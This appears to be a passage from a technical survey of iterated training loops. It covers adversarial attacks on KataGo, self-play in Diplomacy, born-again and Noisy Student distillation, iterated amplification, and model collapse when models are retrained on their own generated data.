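AlphaStar's exploiters were part of its training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* instead built exploiters for a finished program, KataGo. The attacker learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but it played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not see the weights.

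The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely and trained a new attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

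Deeper search helped KataGo little. The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play well above the best humans. With ten million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a very large head start.

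The attacker is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* presents this cycle as a problem for the idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill rises. The spinning-top picture may still describe matches between two strong, conventional players, but it doesn't guarantee that a strong program will beat every weak one.

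KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 of its test games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

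*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2023) | retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
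| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from newer attacks added (May 2024) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | fresh attacker, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | fresh attacker, ring | 4,096 | 4% |
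| New network type (transformer) | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched deeply.

The nine-round defence was itself a training loop. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, at 256 simulations per move. It could also still beat earlier attackers, probably because its training data included games from every previous round. Its results inside the loop therefore looked like steady progress, without cycling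 or forgetting.

The network still hadn't learned a general defence. The attackers all used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the network seems to have learned to handle them one at a time. A new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate defenders found another ring attack using less than 5% of the defender's computation.

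The defence did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations and had stopped improving, whereas the original ring attack had quickly carried over to deeper searches. More rounds might help further, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many variations the defender could train on.

The transformer experiment tested whether the network architecture was the cause. The original networks were convolutional, so they build up their view of the board from small neighbouring patches, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which doesn't have this limitation, on its own self-play games until it reached roughly the level of top humans, but the ring attack beat it too. They now suspect self-play itself, because an equally strong opponent that evaluates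 positions the same way gives a program little reason to explore positions that both misjudge. Tesauro had worried about something similar in games without dice. However, a weakness of neural networks in general could also explain the result.

### Diplomacy and the limits of the guarantee

In Go, a self-play loop could in principle find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategy. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who can't gain by switching also can't make the other player do worse. A program that has learned its half of an equilibrium is therefore safe against any opponent, even if it has never seen a human play.

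That argument fails with three or more players. If one opponent switches strategy, that opponent still can't gain, but a third player can, and the program may lose as a result. The equilibrium also doesn't protect the program if several opponents switch at once. They may even be playing a different equilibrium that is just as stable among themselves.

In the board game Diplomacy, self-play can produce a program that coordinates with copies of itself but not with other players. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and all of them choose their orders at the same time. A unit can support a neighbour's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the neighbour's order, so two allies have to settle on the same plan. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to each other. Suppose two allies could attack either of two regions and will succeed if they pick the same one. Attacking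 together in either region is an equilibrium, and self-play can learn either one. A program that has learned to attack in the north will fail with an ally who always attacks in the south.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the guarantee applies. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a program trained to exploit DORA won about 90% of games against it, so DORA was still far from an equilibrium.

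In the seven-player game, a program that is as good as its opponents should score one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA there against other programs. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a strong program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Both did badly when outnumbered, which suggests that they had learned incompatible ways of playing, not just that one was weaker. A comparison of two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed supports this. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% among six copies from the second, and 3.2% was the score with the roles reversed.

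Starting from human games led the loop to a different equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program by self-play from networks that had first learned to imitate people, and they kept using the imitation network to propose moves. The program scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, so self-play had made it much stronger against human-like opponents, but it scored only 3.2% against six DORAs.

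More generations of self-play would not necessarily close this gap. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) argues that, in games involving cooperation, self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people, even with unlimited computation and memory. For example, if such a game let players talk freely, a program that had only ever played itself would almost certainly not speak English. The rules of a game don't contain the conventions that human players share, so a program has to learn those from human data. The paper's method combines self-play with human data to keep the program's play compatible with people's. Two versions of the program played in a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts, and the paper reports that the method produces a strong agent that plays well with people.

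## Students that become teachers: iterated distillation

A program that classifies photographs can't improve by playing itself, because classifying a photograph doesn't produce a winner as a game of Go does. Its developers can instead use it as a teacher. The trained model labels a set of pictures, a new model learns from those labels, and this student then labels pictures for the next student.

For a picture of a husky, a teacher classifier might give a probability of 0.7 to "dog", 0.25 to "wolf" and the rest to other animals. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) offers the intuition that distillation helps because a student that learns to reproduce all of these probabilities (soft labels) gets more information than it would from the word "dog" alone.

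### Born-again networks

Early work on distillation mostly tried to compress a large model into a small one. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) instead gave the student the same design as the teacher. The first network learned from human labels. A second network, starting from new random weights, learned to match the first one's outputs on the same pictures, then taught a third, which taught a fourth. No new pictures or labels were added after the first network finished training, so the loop was closed.

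The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. The table gives the percentage of test photos that each network misclassified, for four sizes of DenseNet, an image network.

| Network | Trained on human labels | First student | Second student | Third student | Another first student, different random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 | 16.95 |
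| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 | 16.69 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 | 16.36 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.13 | 16.13 | not trained | 16.00 |

Every first student beat its teacher, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Furlanello and colleagues call the later gains "inconsistent but positive" and say that they level off after a few generations. Even this may overstate the later gains. Two first students of DenseNet-112-33 had the same teacher and differed only in their random seed, yet their errors were 0.66 points apart. Only one of the seven later steps in the table changed the error by more than that, so it's hard to distinguish later progress from chance.

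On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten categories, the student beat its teacher in five of eight designs. The students of the two largest networks did slightly worse than their teachers.

Furlanello and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from information about which categories resemble each other. They shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong categories, so that the husky's 0.25 for "wolf" might go to "bus". Students trained on the shuffled labels still beat their teachers in all four designs, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Resemblance between categories therefore seems to explain part of the gain, and the rest seems to come from something simpler, such as the teacher being less confident about some pictures than about others.

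Averaging the predictions of several generations lowered the error further, to 14.9% at best. But such an average does no better than an average of the same number of networks trained independently from scratch, according to the review *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020). *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging generations did worse on CIFAR-10, and that the gap closed as the students relied less on their teachers. This is probably because averaging works best when networks make different mistakes, and a student inherits some of its teacher's. The review adds that a chain's success depends heavily on the network's design, and that researchers have since turned to methods that distil a network from itself within a single training run.

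### Noisy Student

Born-again students trained on the same pictures as their teachers, but Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) gave their students many new ones in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. They trained a first teacher on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and used it to label pictures from a Google collection of about 300 million, ignoring the labels those pictures already had.

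A small network discarded pictures that it couldn't place in any category with a confidence above 0.3. The researchers then kept up to 130,000 pictures per category, choosing those with the highest confidence, and duplicated pictures in categories that had too few. This produced 130 million pictures, 81 million of them unique. Each student trained on these and the original human-labelled photographs together, so no round relied only on labels generated by a model.

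| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, the first teacher's design, human labels only | 66 million | 85.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2, human labels only | 480 million | 85.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2, generation 1 | 480 million | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2, generation 2 | 480 million | 88.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2, generation 3 | 480 million | 88.4% |

The final score was a record at the time. Only the second generation tests the effect of repetition alone, because nothing changed except the teacher. It added half a point. For the third, Xie and colleagues also raised the number of machine-labelled pictures per human-labelled one in each training batch from 14 to 28, so perhaps none of the last 0.3 points came from the better teacher. They report no fourth generation, so the loop stopped while the score was still improving, though by less each time. Computing time may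 have been one reason, since training the large network took up to six days on 2,048 processor cores.

The method is named for the noise that researchers added to the student's training. They randomly distorted its pictures, switched off half of the units in its final layer, and skipped some of its other layers. The teacher labelled clean pictures with none of its units or layers disabled. If the student trained under the same conditions and could match the teacher's probabilities exactly, it would have nothing left to learn from them, just as AlphaGo Zero would not have learned better moves by copying its own move probabilities. With noise, the student has to learn to recognise a dog in a blurred, tilted picture as confidently as the teacher did in the clear one.

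Xie and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to measure how much the noise mattered, with only one generation and the same design for teacher and student.

| Training | 1.3 million machine-labelled pictures | 130 million machine-labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with all the noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without distorted pictures | 83.6% | 84.6% |
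| Student without any added noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| All the noise, but labels from a noisy teacher | 83.7% | 84.4% |

With the smaller set and no noise, the student gained nothing. With 130 million pictures it gained 0.3 points even without noise, which the researchers put down to the randomness of training itself. (The two columns also used different kinds of picture distortion, so they don't isolate the effect of more data.)

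A larger student also helps, because it can learn patterns that the teacher was too small to learn. But size alone explains little of the result, since the large network reached only 85.5% when it trained on human labels.

A student can even outdo its teacher with the same data, the same design and no added noise, because copying tends to average out errors. Suppose people have mislabelled one in ten of a group of similar dog pictures. A teacher that learns the general pattern will give "dog" a probability of about 0.9 for all of them, including the mislabelled ones. Its student then trains on these probabilities, which are less erratic than the original labels.

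### Why repetition eventually hurts

The averaging that removes errors also removes true detail. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses how this happens when a flexible curve is fitted to data repeatedly. It proves that each round of self-distillation strengthens regularisation, the pressure on a model towards simple solutions rather than ones that match every quirk of the data.

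The simplest version is ridge regression, which looks for the function f with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f(x_k)-y_k\right)^2 + c\,R(f)$$

The first part is the average squared error on K training points. R(f) is large for jagged functions, and c sets how heavily to penalise them. The labels can be split into K separate patterns, or components, each with a strength d. Smooth patterns have a large d and jagged ones a small d. The fit keeps a fraction d/(d+c) of each component. If the fitted values then serve as labels for the next round, with the same c, the same fraction applies again, so after t rounds the share left is

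$$\left(\frac{d}{d+c}\right)^t$$

If c = 1, a component with d = 9 keeps nine-tenths of its size each round, and a component with d = 1 keeps half. After five rounds, counting the first fit on the real labels as round one, 59% of the first component remains and 3% of the second.

Whether this helps depends on where the signal is. Suppose the truth is one strong component of size 10, with d = 9, and the weak components, with d = 1, contain only noise whose squares add up to 40. (To keep the sum simple, the strong component has no noise.)

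| Rounds | Strong component left | Weak components left | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 73% | 13% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 12.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 16.8 |

The second round removes more noise than signal. From the third round on, little noise remains and the signal keeps shrinking.

A single fit with a heavier penalty would preserve less of the strong component. Cutting the weak components to 3% in one round would require c = 31, which would leave only 22.5% of the strong component, compared with 59% after five rounds with the lighter penalty. A few rounds can be worth having because repetition separates strong components from weak ones more sharply.

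In the version that Mobahi and colleagues analysed, c isn't fixed. Each round may miss its labels by a set average squared error, ε, and c takes whatever value uses up that allowance. The labels get smaller from round to round while the allowance stays the same. Eventually a function that is zero everywhere comes close enough to the labels to count as a fit, and since zero is also the simplest function, every later round returns it. The paper guarantees at least this many rounds before the collapse:

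$$\frac{\lVert y_0\rVert/\sqrt{K\epsilon}\;-\;1}{\kappa}$$

Here ‖y₀‖ is the overall size of the original labels (the square root of the sum of their squares) and κ is the largest strength divided by the smallest. If ‖y₀‖ is 31 times √(Kε) and κ is 10, the loop is safe for at least three rounds. The paper's small example fits a curve to 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Self-distillation first improved the fit and then flattened the curve, and the solution collapsed after the third round.

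Mobahi and colleagues then ran chains of more than ten rounds with two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on test pictures rose and then fell. They believed no one had observed the fall before, because earlier chains had been so short. Accuracy on the original training labels declined, as their theory predicts. The proof covers squared error, and its setting resembles neural networks only when they are very wide, but the same pattern appeared with cross-entropy, the loss that image classifiers normally use.

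*Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019), which trained four further generations of born-again networks, explains the early gains in almost the opposite way to Mobahi and colleagues. It suggests that each generation inherits knowledge from the last and learns more from the data, so its internal representation gets richer. In Mobahi and colleagues' account, the solution uses fewer and fewer components. The two accounts may describe different loops, since the networks in the 2019 work also trained on the true labels in every generation and could therefore recover what the teacher lost. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* mixes true labels with the teacher's predictions for a similar reason, so that the student isn't limited to the teacher's ability.

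### Denoising, forgetting and when to stop

Born-again networks and the ridge example reuse the same inputs every round. The linear model of Wu and colleagues, in which the inherited error shrinks faster than the signal, draws fresh inputs each time, as Noisy Student did in its first round. It loses signal for a different reason. A model with more coefficients than data points can learn only about the directions its data cover, and it sets everything else to zero. Noise is spread across all directions, so each new random batch of inputs misses some of it. A strong signal lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, so almost every batch covers it well.

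The rise and fall in performance depends on this difference. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, and the test error only rises or only falls. If the signal's direction is overwhelmingly strong, the model loses almost nothing it has learned, and further rounds do almost no harm.

Their formulas also show how the best number of retraining rounds depends on the noise. One example has twice as many coefficients as data points, an input variance of 25 along the signal's direction and 1 elsewhere, and a true coefficient vector of length 1. With a noise variance of 1 in the first labels, the expected error starts at 1.07, falls to 0.69 and then 0.62, and rises to 0.71 in the third round, so two rounds are best. Raising the noise variance to 16 increases the best number only to five. Each round halves the inherited noise, so four more rounds would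 bring it down to the same level, but the last of them would add more error through forgetting than it removed by reducing noise.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the linear model when they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The test error fell and then rose when the initial labels had moderate noise, and it kept falling for longer when they had twice as much.

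In practice nobody knows the true signal, so the stopping point has to come from data. Researchers usually test each round's model on labelled examples kept out of training. Wu and colleagues propose iterated generalised cross-validation, which needs no such examples. It estimates each generation's error on new data by taking its errors on the original noisy labels and correcting for the first model having been fitted to those labels. The loop stops at the round with the lowest estimate. For a linear model with Gaussian inputs, they prove that the estimate becomes exact as the numbers of data points and coefficients grow together. The method still depends on an outside signal, because it compares every generation with the labels that the loop started with.

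### Iterated distillation and amplification

In all of these loops the teacher answers in a single pass, so the student learns from something no more capable than the previous generation's model. A teacher could instead take more time, as AlphaGo Zero does by searching before each move, but AlphaGo Zero needs the rules of Go to determine who won. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version for questions that have no such rules and are too hard for a person to answer or judge alone.

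A person H receives a question and breaks it into smaller ones. Copies of the current model X answer those, and H combines their answers into a reply. Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplify^H(X). The model then learns to predict the team's reply from the question without the intermediate steps, and the improved model replaces X in the team. Forming the team is called amplification, and training the model to imitate it is called distillation.

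At the start X answers at random and can't help H, so it learns to answer only the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then solve slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. In one of the paper's examples, H has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks, and split each question further, for instance dividing cost into construction and maintenance. H decides how to weigh the answers, and the hope is that X learns these value judgements along with the skill.

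The experiments used far simpler questions. In one task, the model sees a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and has to say where an item ends up after k applications of the rule, for k up to 63. Looking up a single application is always possible. The method splits larger numbers in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))$$

Two or three applications need only lookups. Once X has learned to answer these in one step, the team can do four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on, reaching 63 in five levels. The other four tasks were finding the shortest path in a network, finding the root of a tree, evaluating a chain of definitions, and summing a function's values over many inputs.

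The model learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. A second model learned to imitate H and did most of the splitting, so the amplified version needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, compared with the tens of millions of worked examples needed for ordinary training.

In these runs, collecting demonstrations, answering questions and training all happened at the same time, so there are no separate rounds to count. The tasks grew from 8 items to 64 along the way. The closest equivalent to a generation count is the five levels of the permutation task, where each level depends on answers the model learned at the level below.

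This dependence could let errors build up. Suppose that X gets 99% of the easiest permutation questions right and that every harder question needs two correct answers from the level below. If nothing corrects the mistakes, accuracy falls to 98% at the second level, then 96%, 92% and 85% at the fifth. It would fall further because X imitates the team imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues observed the start of this effect. X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below.

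Several features of the method work against such a build-up. The levels aren't frozen, so when X gets better at easy questions, the answers it learns from for harder questions also improve. The splitting procedure can also check answers. In the shortest-path task, it compares two proposed first steps, rejects any that aren't connected to the starting point, and returns a question mark when the answers don't fit together. To keep training stable, the researchers used an average of X's weights over the last 1,000 or so batches instead of the newest weights. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a further safeguard, in which the amplified team inspects the model itself whenever the target it imitates changes.

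Christiano and colleagues also argue that the team doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. But if imitating the team loses more than the gain from teamwork, the next team will start from a weaker model than the last.

The experiments can't show whether that holds for questions like the one about the transit system, because a hand-written program played the part of H, the splits were known to work, and every single-step lookup returned a correct fact, which gave training a steady outside signal. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can divide up real problems this way. They are optimistic mainly because human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model would be easier to coordinate because they have no competing interests. But members of an organisation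 know different things and so can catch each other's mistakes, whereas copies of one model are likely to share blind spots.

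## Retraining on unselected output: model collapse

Born-again networks learned from the full set of probabilities their teachers gave for each picture. A model that generates text or images usually passes on less information, because the next model is trained only on samples of its output and has to infer the probabilities from them. If a teacher gives the label "wolf" a probability of 0.25 for a picture of a husky, and the student gets four sampled labels, there is a 32% chance that none of them is "wolf". When nobody filters the samples or adds other data, such losses build up over the generations. Researchers first described model collapse in loops of this kind.

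### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A bell curve (a Gaussian) is a simple generative model with two adjustable numbers, its mean and its variance. Suppose the original data have mean 0 and variance 1. The first generation draws n values from the original curve and calculates their mean and variance. Each later generation does the same, drawing from a curve with the mean and variance that the previous generation calculated.

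The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which makes the observed values most probable, is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Its expected size is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced the values, so after t generations the expected variance is

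$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

About 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations when n = 100, and after 1,000 generations when n = 1,000. The loop therefore lasts for roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation.

Each generation's mean differs from the previous one's by a random step, and the mean's expected squared distance from its original value grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. In the end, all samples in a run are at a single point, whose location varies from run to run as much as the original data varied.

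Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but the curve still collapses. Each generation now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain, for example, leaves 99%. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. The average over all runs stays at 1 only because a few very rare runs have an enormous variance. With the biased estimate, a typical run keeps only about 13% after 100 generations. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports degradation with maximum-likelihood estimates for several other common distributions, and also finds that the bias makes it worse.

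In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved a general version for the unbiased estimate, where the original data don't have to follow a bell curve. If the number of samples per generation is fixed, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

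In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied the same loop and concluded that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use. The formula above gives an idea of what "fast enough" means. If the generations draw 100, 200, 300 samples and so on, the expected variance is still 95% of its original value after 100 generations but eventually falls toward zero. If they draw 100, 400, 900 and so on, it never falls below about 98%.

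### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss in the bell-curve example "statistical approximation error". It comes from having a finite number of samples and would disappear with infinitely many.

The same error removes rare items, such as uncommon words. If a word makes up one in 1,000 of the words a model produces, and the next model is trained on 1,000 of those words, there is a 37% chance that the word is missing from the training data. A model that copies the frequencies in its training data then gives the word a probability of zero, so it can't come back. After enough generations, only one word is left. Each word's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data, so the most common word is the most likely to survive but isn't certain to.

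A second source, functional expressivity error, arises when a model can't represent the data. A single bell curve can't match data with two peaks, however many samples it is fitted to. If this were the only error, it would occur just once, because the second generation would be fitted to data from a curve it can represent exactly.

Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others. This tendency needn't be harmful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* models chains of learners, each trained on data generated by its predecessor, and predicts that a chain can settle on a stable, structured dataset. The networks are linear, so it is unclear how far this applies to language models.

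The three errors can compound or partly offset each other. For example, a more flexible model may come closer to the true distribution, or it may reproduce the noise in its sample more closely and pass it on. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

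### The first experiments with text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each block of 64 tokens with another 64. They trained the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran each experiment five times.

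They measured performance by perplexity on the original test set. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles.

In one setting, later generations trained for five passes over the artificial data and saw none of the original. Shumailov and colleagues report that performance worsened by 20 to 28 points, though the models still learned part of the task. In the other setting, the researchers added a random 10% of the original data in each generation and trained for ten passes, and performance got only slightly worse. This suggests that even a modest share of real data helps a lot, though the number of passes also changed.

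The text deteriorated more visibly than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Much of the output was repetitive, so the researchers tried penalising repetition, but the next models did even worse, with perplexity about twice as high.

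Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, as expected when rare cases are lost. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced, and these new errors then became training data.

OPT-125M wrote each continuation using beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so the samples were not purely random and already favoured typical text. The prompts came from the original articles in every generation, which should have kept the output closer to the original subject matter. The experiment also fine-tuned a model that had already learned a good deal of English. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes itself as the first study of language models trained from scratch in such a loop. According to *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*,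 that study found that the models' output lost diversity and eventually collapsed to a single point.

Image generators usually have a setting that trades variety for quality. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied how this setting affects a retraining loop. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease. They represent the setting as a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the model samples at random from everything it has learned, and smaller values keep it closer to its most typical outputs. When the model is a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance before each round of sampling. If λ is 0.9, the expected variance falls to about 35% of its original value after ten generations, even if each generation's estimate of the variance is unbiased.

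In the main experiments, each generation was a new network trained only on pictures from its predecessors. One series used StyleGAN2 to generate photographs of faces. Another generated handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. With λ = 1, both quality and variety fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. With λ = 0.8, the digits stayed realistic, but their variety shrank until the model was drawing practically one version of each.

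Someone who looked only at the quality of individual pictures would have judged the second loop a success. In any loop that keeps the best-looking output, choosing typical examples can hide the collapse and speed it up.

Alemohammad and colleagues then kept the original photographs in every generation's training set and added generated ones. This delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In a third loop, each generation also received new real data. With enough new data, quality and variety stopped declining, and the final result no longer depended on how good the first model was.

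### Replacing and accumulating data

In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept all the data, so their third model trained on the original data plus the output of the first two.

They analysed the difference with linear regression, extending earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. The model predicts a label y from d inputs, with one coefficient for each. Each generation labels T data points using the previous generation's fitted coefficients and adds fresh noise of variance σ². Unlike the linear loop of Wu, Yang and Sun, this one has more data points than coefficients, so the fit loses no signal. However, the new noise in the labels adds error in every generation.

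If each dataset replaces the last, these errors simply add up. After n generations the expected test error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If the data accumulate, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error always stays below 1.64 times that of the first generation.

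The squares appear because each new dataset makes up a smaller part of the total. In this setting, every generation labels the same T input points, so fitting all the data gives the average of the fits to the separate datasets. Let ŵ be the fitted coefficients. A fit to the newest dataset alone would give the previous coefficients plus a new error, e. The average is therefore

$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

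The tenth generation adds a tenth of its error to the coefficients, and so a hundredth to the squared error.

Accumulation also gives later generations more data, which could explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a loop in which each dataset is entirely synthetic but grows to the size it would have had with accumulation. The error in this loop grows logarithmically with the number of generations. The table gives errors as multiples of the first generation's error, and the values in the middle column are approximate.

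| Generation | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

A larger dataset therefore slows the damage, but only keeping the old data puts a ceiling on it.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple stories for young children. In each generation they trained a new model from scratch and sampled a new set of stories as large as the original. The models' predictions on held-out stories got steadily worse when each new set replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or improved when it was added to that data. When synthetic stories accumulated without the originals, predictions still got worse, but more slowly. Sampling that favoured likely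 words sped up the decline, as a smaller λ did for images.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. Keeping original data from outside the loop in the training set evidently mattered more than whether people had written it.

Results from the other two tests were more mixed. With replacement, a diffusion model that generated the shapes of drug molecules got much worse in the first generation trained on synthetic data, then changed little for the rest of the eight rounds. With accumulation, its error stayed roughly constant. A third model learned to compress and reconstruct photographs of faces. With replacement, it ended up producing essentially one face. With accumulation, its error still rose, though much more slowly, and it kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers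 in which a different image model, trained on much less data, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation. The proof for linear regression evidently doesn't guarantee that every neural network will stay stable.

### Disagreements about the meaning of collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It concludes that synthetic data can cause collapse even if they make up only 1% of the training set. However, it studies what happens as the dataset grows while the share of flawed synthetic data stays fixed, and it defines a collapsed model as one that more data no longer improve.

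A simple regression shows why this can happen. Suppose the synthetic labels follow coefficients that differ from the true ones by δ, and a fraction p of all data points are synthetic. With unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are wrong by pδ, so the squared error can't fall below p²δ². If p is 1%, that is one ten-thousandth of the squared error from training only on synthetic data. This floor makes no practical difference for a small dataset, where other errors are far larger, but it matters to a developer who is relying on ever larger datasets to keep making a model more accurate.

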